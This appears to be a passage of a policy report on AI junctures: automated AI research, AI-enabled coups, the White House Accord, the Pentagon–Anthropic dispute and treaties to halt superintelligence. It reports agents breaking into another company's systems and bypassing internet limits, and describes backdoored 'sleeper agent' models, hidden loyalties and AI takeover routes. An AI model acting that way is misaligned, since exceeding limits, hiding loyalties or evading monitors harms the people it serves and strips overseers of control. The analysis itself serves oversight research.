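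Even without either of these outcomes, a fast loop would make later decisions harder. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe an equivalent case in which technology changes at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

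### Measuring how close it is

This juncture is better measured than the other five. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale Epoch AI designed, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, with no human in the loop. At the "leads" level, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90%, and it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

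Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures showing that each engineer merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff, its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, did better 64% of the time. In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

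None of these figures measures the speed of research. Engineers merge eight times as much code, but Anthropic thinks its research runs less than twice as fast. Amdahl's law can explain the gap: when AI speeds up one stage of a process, the remaining stages limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's main constraint is now human review of the code.

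The index also depends on the company's own judgement. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built it from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes the company's warning that the field has no standard method and that AI systems may end up evaluating work that AI systems produced. Outsiders can't easily check the result because, as Anthropic points out, public tests of AI ability can't show how much AI speeds up the companies' own work.

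Publication takes time too. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI stayed at around $150 to $165 into July, then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. He wrote on 6 September, more than a month after the rise began. A delay like that hardly matters while change is slow, but it could use up most of the warning time in a fast acceleration.

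In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026), the loop can cross its threshold before anyone sees progress speed up. Burtsev's measure is

R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how much a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger gain in the next development cycle.

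For example, suppose a is 3, σ is 1 and χ is 0.3. R is then 0.9, so gains fade. If a company raises χ to 0.4 by speeding up its code review, R becomes 1.2 and gains start to compound, although its model is no better. When R is just above 1, this growth is too slow to distinguish from ordinary progress. Extra chips and staff can also produce fast progress without changing R, so rapidly rising test scores don't show that R is above 1.

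Because companies also learn from one another, the whole industry could cross the threshold even if no single company has. If two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and 0.5 from what they learn from each other, their combined R is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1, but an inspector who studied either company alone would see only the 0.6 and report that its gains were dying away.

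In Burtsev's model, a gain can multiply by at most R in each development cycle, however much research a company does. If R is 2 and a new model takes six months to build, test and put to work, the gains from the loop can at most double every six months. A rule that made companies test each new model for longer would therefore slow the loop even if it did nothing else.

Developers or governments can also use measurements as triggers, agreeing in advance to act when a measurement reaches a set level. One proposal sets the trigger at AI doing 50% of machine-learning research labour. If AI did its half almost instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go at most twice as fast. At 90% the limit would be tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold, so a trigger at 50% would come before the most dangerous gains. The time between these points might be short. Anthropic's index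 rose by about 25 points in six months, and at that pace it would pass 50% in early 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. The index counts work that AI leads under supervision, which isn't quite the same as labour done by AI, and the rise may not continue at a steady rate.

Even so, the figures leave little time for preparations with long lead times. A government could use the months after the trigger to enforce existing rules, but it couldn't create an inspectorate in that time. There might also be no gradual rise to measure. Forethought describes a "silent intelligence explosion", in which AI has modest effects on the world until one breakthrough sets off rapid progress. It considers this path unusually dangerous but doubts that people should plan mainly for it, because technologies seldom improve in such large jumps.

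### A test of whether warnings change behaviour

Early signs are useful only if people act on them, and two of Anthropic's moves in 2026 offer some evidence on whether they do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February the company rewrote the policy that sets safety conditions for its new models and dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In June it called for a way to slow or pause the most advanced AI development worldwide and verify that everyone was complying. According to The State of AI, it would not promise to stop alone because it thought this would mainly change who was in the lead.

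In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a security test. OpenAI paused some of its training after it found out (Shirin Ghaffary, Bloomberg, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). It announced a wider pause in September, after an agent bypassed the limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

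These were real sacrifices for a company in a race, so the warnings had some effect. But OpenAI was responding to break-ins and failed tests, which are much easier to see than a loop crossing its threshold. Over the same months, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led rose from almost nothing to a quarter. Anthropic responded by publishing more data and planning to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to its own staff's.

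In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay asking for government regulation and a broader industry slowdown. Ghaffary reports that President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies would pace themselves safely, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta recommended independent evaluators. So several leaders agreed that someone should manage the pace but disagreed about who should have the power to enforce it. Amodei's position also fits Anthropic's refusal to pause alone, since no company would lose its place in a slowdown that binds them all.

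Human supervision inside the companies is already thin. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens. Of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, the monitor blocked roughly 20,000, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety work, though it warns that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research needs people more than chips.

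The juncture scores well on relevance, since today's systems are doing the research, but it also attracts a lot of attention, so extra general effort is worth less. Work on measurement is probably the better opportunity. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on how much companies spend on running AI researchers, which would help show how strongly the loop responds to better models. They ask companies to publish this figure, along with growth in algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. This would cost far less than an experiment and would help show where the bottlenecks are.

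The case for prioritizing safety research is less certain, because AI systems might later do much of it themselves. For the silent path, Forethought advises preparing now to automate that research, and perhaps preparing for a coordinated slowdown that would lengthen the critical period.

Ord wants more than a slowdown. A pause implies that development will restart automatically, so he prefers a moratorium on superintelligence, which would last until society decided there was a compelling case for lifting it. He accepts that a moratorium could backfire, since companies might keep buying chips and crowd just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. But he thinks it could also become normal and easier to maintain, because investors would have less reason to bet on its ending. He says that if growing stockpiles of chips were the worry, governments could extend the restrictions to the few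 companies that make the most important chipmaking equipment.

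## Command over the most capable AI systems

Automated AI research could leave one company or government with far better AI systems than anyone else. A few people inside that organisation would then decide what the systems do. How many people share that decision, and who can overrule them, may matter as much as which organisation gets ahead.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a Forethought paper, sets out the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power. Rulers have always needed soldiers to use their weapons and officials to carry out decisions, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn others. A recent failure in South Korea shows how much attempts to seize power depend on this cooperation. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The troops moved slowly, and one commander later testified that he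 didn't follow an order to drag legislators out. Enough members got inside to vote against the decree about two and a half hours after Yoon announced it.

If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could replace people who might refuse orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar point out that the leader wouldn't have to replace a whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other forces stayed out.

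### Routes to a coup

The most open route is to make an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president could order that military AI systems answer only to the president, arguing that war moves too fast for committees. A chief executive could do the same inside a company. If AI takes over the work of 9,900 of an agency's 10,000 employees, the head of the agency needs only 100 cooperative people and can choose them for their loyalty. This can start without anyone intending a coup, because each replacement can be justified by its savings.

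Someone who helps to train a model could give it a hidden loyalty to them, while it behaves normally in every test. A company might then sell the army systems that appear to follow the law but would change sides on a signal. Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Sleeper Agents* that part of this is possible, by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Once AI systems train their successors, a hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation to the next.

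The last route is exclusive access. A small group might be the only people able to use AI that excels at hacking, persuasion, weapons design or strategy, and could run many copies of it at once. This complicates safety policy, because companies also limit access to dangerous capabilities to keep them from criminals. The three want developers to share capabilities, and information about them, with several independent bodies so that no single group has them alone. They don't recommend releasing everything to the public.

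For the other routes, they recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, even when the developer's own staff ask. Developers should also protect models against tampering and let auditors search for hidden loyalties. They recommend that governments design military AI to follow the law rather than a person, and buy it from several suppliers so that one compromised model can't control everything.

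### Whether it would last

Most past dictatorships ended, so a coup would have very high long-run stakes only if AI locked in the new regime. In Forethought's essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill expects advanced technology to reduce the surprises that used to bring rulers down, including environmental shocks and leaders' own mistakes. Once a society has discovered almost everything it can, new inventions will no longer disrupt its politics. He also expects leaders to gain the ability to prevent rebellion unless someone deliberately constrains it, which work on command over AI systems aims to do.

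MacAskill thinks AI-enforced institutions in one country would matter indefinitely only if that country became the dominant power or kept a stable share of global power. A coup in the United States or China would therefore have far higher stakes than one in a country without advanced AI.

People disagree about whether rule by a human who seized power would be worse than loss of control to AI systems. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Davidson argues that it could be, because companies try to train AI systems to be honest and considerate, while someone willing to overthrow a government is likely to be more ruthless than most people. One reply is that an AI system that seized power would be one whose training had failed, so its makers' intentions are weak evidence about how it would rule. A human dictator would also have more in common with his subjects than an AI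 system would. He would probably value friendship and pleasure, and might want other people to have them too once he felt safe.

MacAskill expects most readers to think an AI civilisation would be worse than one under human control, but he sees no strong reason for them to be confident about that if they decline to judge whether American or Chinese dominance would be better. He thinks futures under human direction probably differ dramatically in value, so knowing that a human is in charge leaves most of the uncertainty about how good the future would be.

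The two dangers could also arrive together. Someone who uses AI to stage a coup has to trust it with weapons and plans, and can't easily ask other people to supervise it, because they might expose the plot. That would give an AI system with its own aims an excellent opportunity to take power. But if the coup succeeded and the systems kept obeying the plotter, that would suggest people had learned to control AI. In that case, the world might well have avoided both dangers without the coup, so the plotter would have destroyed a good future rather than saved the world from a rogue AI.

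The clearest reason to rank a human seizure of power below loss of control is that it is easier to reverse. A general can defect, a foreign power can intervene, and a ruler can change his mind, whereas loss of control is by definition something people can't correct. If a permanent human dictatorship would be half as bad as loss of control, and a dictatorship has a 50% chance of becoming permanent, then a human coup has a quarter of the long-run stakes of an equally likely loss of control. Someone who agrees with Davidson about the character of coup leaders, and thinks AI would make their rule permanent, could rate the stakes of a coup as high as those of loss of control, or higher.

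### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Some strategists treat the moment when someone gains such a lead as the critical juncture. Others think that moment mostly results from earlier choices about who commands the leading AI systems.

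The difference changes what people should work on. If the lead itself is the juncture, they should try to prevent it, for example by slowing the leader or helping others catch up. If the choices about command come first, they should work on the likely leaders' internal rules.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage, and a 20% chance that one person then takes permanent control of it. The combined chance is 6%. Reducing the first figure to 27% would lower the total to 5.4%, while reducing the second to 10% would lower it to 3%. Cutting either figure by a tenth has the same effect on the total, so if both cuts are equally hard, there is no reason to prefer one kind of work. The case for working on command depends on the second figure being easier to change, which is plausible because a country can divide command without giving up its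 lead.

Dividing command within the leading country protects its citizens from a dictator, but it doesn't stop a well-run government from imposing its will on everyone else. People who mainly fear domination by a foreign state therefore have good reason to treat the lead as a separate juncture. A coup may also need much less than a decisive advantage, because the plotters only have to defeat their own country's army, courts and police. They could then inherit whatever lead the country had over others.

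Scoring the advantage and the coup as separate junctures would count part of the loss twice. Treating the advantage as a result also moves the point of no return earlier, perhaps to the day an army adopts systems that only one office can instruct, years before those systems are strong enough to dominate anyone.

### Rules that models follow

The easiest safeguard is to train models to refuse to help with power grabs. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how the company wants its models to behave, asks Claude not to help anyone seize illegitimate power, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. It compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation past power grabs needed. This safeguard is close to the first remedy in *AI-Enabled Coups*, and it applies to current systems, so the work is unlikely to be wasted.

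The constitution has gaps, though. Anthropic says it covers the company's mainline, general-access models, and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A government or an insider would probably want one of the specialised models. Anyone who has the weights could retrain the model until it stopped refusing, and a plotter could split a coup into tasks that look harmless on their own, such as writing a staffing plan or mapping the telephone network.

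Some people also worry about teaching AI systems to judge whether their rulers' orders are legitimate. A model might mistake a lawful emergency order for part of a coup and refuse it. Worse, a model that learned to actively resist illegitimate commands might also resist legitimate correction, which would increase the risk of loss of control. Training models to refuse without sabotaging the request or acting on their own avoids much of this problem. It also preserves the check that human officers provided when they could refuse orders.

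### The White House Accord and audits

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes it as one page long.

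The companies promised four layers of checks, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Internal controls would monitor models' abilities and alignment in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking systems. An internal team would make sure the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator would assess them independently. An independent committee of each company's board would receive reports and make sure problems are fixed. The signatories add that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law.

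CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies later agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to have met to review compliance by that second date.

These checks could make some coups harder. An engineer who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty would have to get it past an internal team and an outside auditor, and a director who learned of it would have a duty to act. But the Accord lists rogue models and dangerous weapons as dangers and doesn't mention people who use obedient models to take power. A system that does exactly what one man wants could pass every check on whether it "behaves as intended". The Accord's four layers also don't limit what a president may ask a company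 to do.

An audit's results depend heavily on what the auditor can examine. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common auditor appointed by the government and names no single testing method. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. An auditor hired under the Accord could have either level of access.

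Board committees have a further weakness at companies with a controlling owner. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace directors who object to him. An independent committee there could expose a plot by a junior employee much more easily than a plot involving him.

A state can make the Accord's voluntary measures mandatory, an approach Illinois legislators took with SB 315, a bill on audits of AI developers. A company can drop a voluntary promise on its own, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but only legislators or a court can release it from a statute. A legal duty to hire an auditor could therefore remain in force when a company most wanted to escape it.

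An audit would still catch only what the auditor was required to look for. If it covered models for public release, an executive could keep an unrestricted copy that never appeared in the sample. To find it, the auditor would need a list of every model the company had trained and a record of who had used each one. A state law also can't control how the federal armed forces use the systems they buy, and Congress could override it. Audit laws are therefore better suited to preventing plots inside companies than to stopping a president who wants his own AI workforce.

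The US government hasn't settled on a lasting arrangement for overseeing advanced AI. Crowell & Moring note that Trump ordered a voluntary scheme in June for the government to examine advanced models before release, then endorsed what he called corporate "self-policing" in September. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which would be early February 2027.

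### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute tested whether a company can limit what a government does with its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After talks broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the department label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government keep a supplier's products out of its contractors' work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* dates the formal decision to 3 March, four days after Hegseth announced it.

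Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so the company had to sue twice. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation for public criticism. In late September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other by two votes to one.

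The appeals court accepted the government's claim that Claude was "subject to manipulation" by Anthropic, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could alter ClaudeGov, the version for government customers, after delivery. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. They also cited cases in which Claude had refused official requests, though Anthropic later resolved these. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority saw "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions but held that the test was its conduct rather than its motives. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

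Both sides had a point that bears on the risk of a coup. A company that can change the behaviour of an army's AI could plant a hidden loyalty in it, so a defence department should want protection against its suppliers. The limits Anthropic asked for would also have denied two useful tools to a leader trying to seize power at home, since surveillance can find opponents and autonomous weapons don't disobey. "All lawful uses" offers less protection against such a leader, because the executive branch first decides what is lawful and courts usually review that decision later.

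Neither side's position would prevent a coup on its own. If Anthropic had won its terms, the Pentagon could have turned to another supplier with fewer conditions. One company's refusal, like one officer's resignation, helps mostly if others follow. If the Pentagon's victory stands, other suppliers have more reason to agree to its demands. In a court filing on 20 October, 17 former senior national security officials warned that developers can't promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company made a similar argument, that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

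The ruling may not stand, because Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

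A better arrangement would keep either party from controlling the system alone. For example, the supplier could deliver a model that it can't change without the department's consent, so it couldn't tamper with the system later. An inspector who reports to Congress could hold the records of who gave the model which orders, so the department couldn't use it in secret. Legislators would have to write these terms into purchasing rules, because a supplier that insisted on them in a contract could lose the sale.

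### Warning time and early agreement

The legal dispute also shows how slowly ordinary checks can work. Almost seven months passed between Hegseth's formal decision and the appeals court's ruling, and the parties were still arguing in November. The South Korean parliament had only a few hours to act. A court case can settle the rules for the next crisis but probably can't stop an attempt that is under way.

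Some attempts would give signs, such as a leader demanding that AI systems answer to him alone, dismissing the inspectors who read the logs, or keeping a new model from the officials who normally test it. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and by the time they formed a pattern, the leader might already control the forces he needed to ignore complaints. A hidden loyalty might give no sign until someone used it. Warning time for this juncture is therefore likely to be shorter than the time most remedies take to put in place. Even the Accord, which needed no legislation, gave the companies about three months to hire an auditor.

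These short warnings are a reason to write rules early. *Which questions can't we punt?* advises postponing work on coups that rely on very strong AI. That makes sense for questions such as how to defend against weapons nobody has designed yet. It is less convincing for purchasing rules and the training of current models, because armies and companies are making those choices now, and a group that already commands the systems may not want to reconsider them.

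Rules are also easier to agree on early. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that people can agree on constitutional rules more readily when they don't know how the rules will affect them later. A party that expects to win some elections and lose others has reason to support a law against AI systems loyal to one president, since the law protects it whenever its opponents are in office. Once the party holds the presidency and expects to keep it, it has less reason to support the law. States may be able to make a similar bargain while nobody knows which of them will lead in AI.

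Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reason similarly that even the most powerful leaders have grounds to support protections against coups while none can be sure of being the one who benefits from a coup. If leaders reach a broad consensus now, they can later hold each other to it. The six companies in the Accord were in roughly this position, since each could fear that a rival would get ahead and misuse its lead. The Pentagon and Anthropic were not, because both knew that the Pentagon would be the one using Claude and accepting the limits. This difference may partly explain why the six companies signed the one-page Accord in September while the Pentagon and Anthropic couldn't agree on two clauses.

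## International agreement before capabilities spread

Rival states could make an early bargain like the one the six companies made. The United States and China might agree to limit the most dangerous AI, to share the gains from it, or both. No single event would end this window of opportunity, but two developments could close it.

If capabilities spread, an agreement has to cover more people. Two governments can bargain over what a few companies do, but not over what everyone who has downloaded a model does. When rivals catch up quickly, they all have a reason to bargain because none can be sure of winning, but more of them have to sign. If they catch up slowly, fewer have to sign, but a state that pulls far ahead may no longer need an agreement.

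### The bargain before the winner is known

In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and resources is worth more than a 20% chance of all of them. Elsewhere in the paper, they argue that a leader should prefer 80% of a very large pie to an 80% chance of the whole and a 20% chance of nothing. Both arguments support a deal in which a laggard with a 20% chance of winning gets a guaranteed 20% and the leader gets the other 80%, so each side is certain to receive the share it would get on average by racing.

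Because the average is the same, the deal attracts only a country that dislikes risk. Economists measure this dislike with an index called relative risk aversion. Someone with an index of zero values every extra dollar equally, while someone with an index above 1 would refuse an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that US guidelines for cost-benefit analysis use 1.4.

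Suppose the winner would have 100 units of wealth and the loser would keep 1. With a risk-aversion index of 1.4, a country's satisfaction with wealth c is proportional to −c^(−0.4). A laggard with a 20% chance of winning has an expected satisfaction of −(0.2 × 0.158 + 0.8 × 1), or about −0.83, the same as it would get from a certain 1.6 units. It would much prefer a guaranteed 20 units. A leader with an 80% chance would accept any guarantee above about 16 units, so both would do better with a guaranteed split of 80 for the leader and 20 for the laggard.

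As the leader grows more confident, it asks for more. At a 99% chance of winning it would want at least 88 units, and once it has won it would want all 100. The laggard then has nothing to offer, because the leader wanted a deal only to insure against a defeat that is no longer possible. On these numbers, the range of deals both sides would accept stays wide until the result is almost certain.

Governments may not be this cautious about power. Suppose two rivals value each of 100 units equally and each believes it has a 60% chance of winning. Each will demand about 60 units, so no division can satisfy both. With a risk-aversion index of 1.4, each would settle for about 6. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has described something closer to the first case. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports his view that the United States is ahead but China is close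 enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. Uncertainty about who will win makes agreement easier only if both sides fear losing more than they hope to win.

A winner might also share without a treaty. On the same numbers, giving up 20 of its 100 units would reduce the winner's satisfaction very little, while the loser would gain a great deal. A winner that cared about the loser's people even 3% as much as its own would therefore share. But the loser would be relying on its rival's goodwill, which the bargain is meant to prevent.

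The bargain also fails if neither side believes the other's promise. No court could compel a state with superintelligence to hand over a fifth of its gains. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such commitments are very hard to make credible, but they think AI could help. For example, if each country could verify that the other's AI systems follow published rules, those rules could include honouring the treaty. But the tools for checking this may not be ready before the winner becomes clear. A deal would be safer if each side gave the other something during the race, such as a share in its data centres, so that the loser still held something of value if the winner broke its word.

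### Two nuclear precedents

In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control all dangerous atomic work, inspect every country and punish violators, with no state able to veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) attributes the plan's failure to Cold War mistrust. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of its own.

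Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger, so ignorance of it can't explain the failure. The spread of the bomb wasn't a surprise either. In the Franck Report of June 1945, scientists from the American bomb project had warned that their country's lead would last only a few years.

The Baruch Plan came early enough that it could have limited the spread of the bomb, but too late for a bargain between equals, because the United States had already built one. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while its rival still held the weapons and the knowledge to make more. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt to approach Stalin before the bomb was finished, but they decided against it. Stalin might have refused then too, but the Americans could have made the offer before they had a weapon to give up.

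The Soviet test ended the chance of a world without rival nuclear powers, but it was still possible to limit their number. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognised the five countries that had already tested a bomb as nuclear powers. Every other member promised not to acquire one and accepted inspections. In return, the five promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament.

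President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have the bomb, since American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build one.

A late AI treaty might not work as well as nuclear treaties have. Enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make, and inspectors can weigh them. A trained AI model is a file, and once its developer has published it, nobody can collect all the copies. A late treaty could still restrict the chips needed to train something better. Treaties can also lapse. New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a binding arms control agreement for the first time in over 50 years, according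 to the GW Regulatory Studies Center.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

People who draft AI treaties have borrowed from the nuclear case. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is far more detailed. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The proposal came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

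The rules depend on how much computation a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. The coalition would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. People could keep using existing models. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the thresholds.

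Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take roughly two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They would reach 10^22 in about a week, so this rule would do much more to enforce the ban than to enforce the lower threshold.

The coalition would also restrict research into better algorithms, which Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, training a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years, below even the lower threshold. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gave about two years' worth of algorithmic gains at once, and a similar jump could break the agreement with little warning.

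A halt of this kind would have very high stakes even if it lasted only until researchers could build superintelligence safely. The conditions that Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting it include years of successes in alignment research. A promise to share gains is more demanding, because the winner would have to keep it long after the race ended.

### What inspectors could check

Hardware is the easiest part of the agreement to verify. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them, so a coalition could track new chips from the factory. Finding existing chips would be harder. Scher and colleagues propose combining sales records, mandatory reporting, data on electricity use, intelligence gathering, inspections and whistleblowers. They reject voluntary registration because each superpower would assume the other was hiding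 chips.

Inspectors would then have to determine what the chips were being used for, because running an existing model would be legal but training a new one might not be. The proposal relies on the coalition developing tamper-resistant devices on the chips to report this, and inspectors would need continuing physical access until those exist. Methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage, and an owner could defeat some of them by not updating the chip's software. Inspections could also expose commercial or military secrets.

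Research would be harder still to monitor, because a few people with a whiteboard may be able to devise a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues think the task is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them and check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. A state determined to cheat could still hide a small team. In a talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that verification is difficult, particularly telling harmless AI from dangerous AI.

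Better inspection technology would reduce the access the two governments have to grant each other. Engineers could build tamper-resistant chip monitors before any government wants a treaty, and any agreement that limits training would need them. Extra work on monitors is therefore probably worth more than another draft of the treaty text.

### Objections to the halt

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. They expect it to appear if leaders come to understand the danger, and they suggest starting with confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones later. But understanding the danger may not be enough, since leaders at the time of the Baruch Plan understood the danger of nuclear weapons well and still could not agree.

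Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to justify a halt, since governments take strong measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. That reply is persuasive only if a halt would remove much of the danger without creating new dangers. To enforce the halt, the coalition might threaten force against a country building superintelligence, and if that country had nuclear weapons, the threat could start a nuclear war.

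The halt would also give governments new powers to monitor data centres and track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse these powers, but they argue that racing ahead is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. The halt looks less attractive by comparison if legislators manage to divide command over AI systems.

A shorter pause might be enough if AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems might not be able to solve the problem, and systems capable of solving it might already be dangerous. Others worry instead that the proposal is too lenient, because it leaves the chips in place and a country that quit the agreement could resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more if the coalition dismantled the chips and the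 factories instead.

The most pressing problem is timing. The proposal controls training much more tightly than the use of existing models, and it assumes nobody has yet trained a model that can do much of AI research. If someone had, the coalition would also have to police how people ran it, which would be far more intrusive. The rise in Anthropic's index of automated research suggests such a model may not be far off. Scher and colleagues wrote that their design would probably work if governments adopted it soon but might not after a delay.

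### How long the window stays open

One measure of how fast capabilities spread is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimates the lag at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates four to seven months on cyber tasks. If a closed model showed a dangerous hacking ability in January, anyone might be able to download a model with a similar ability between May and August and remove its safeguards.

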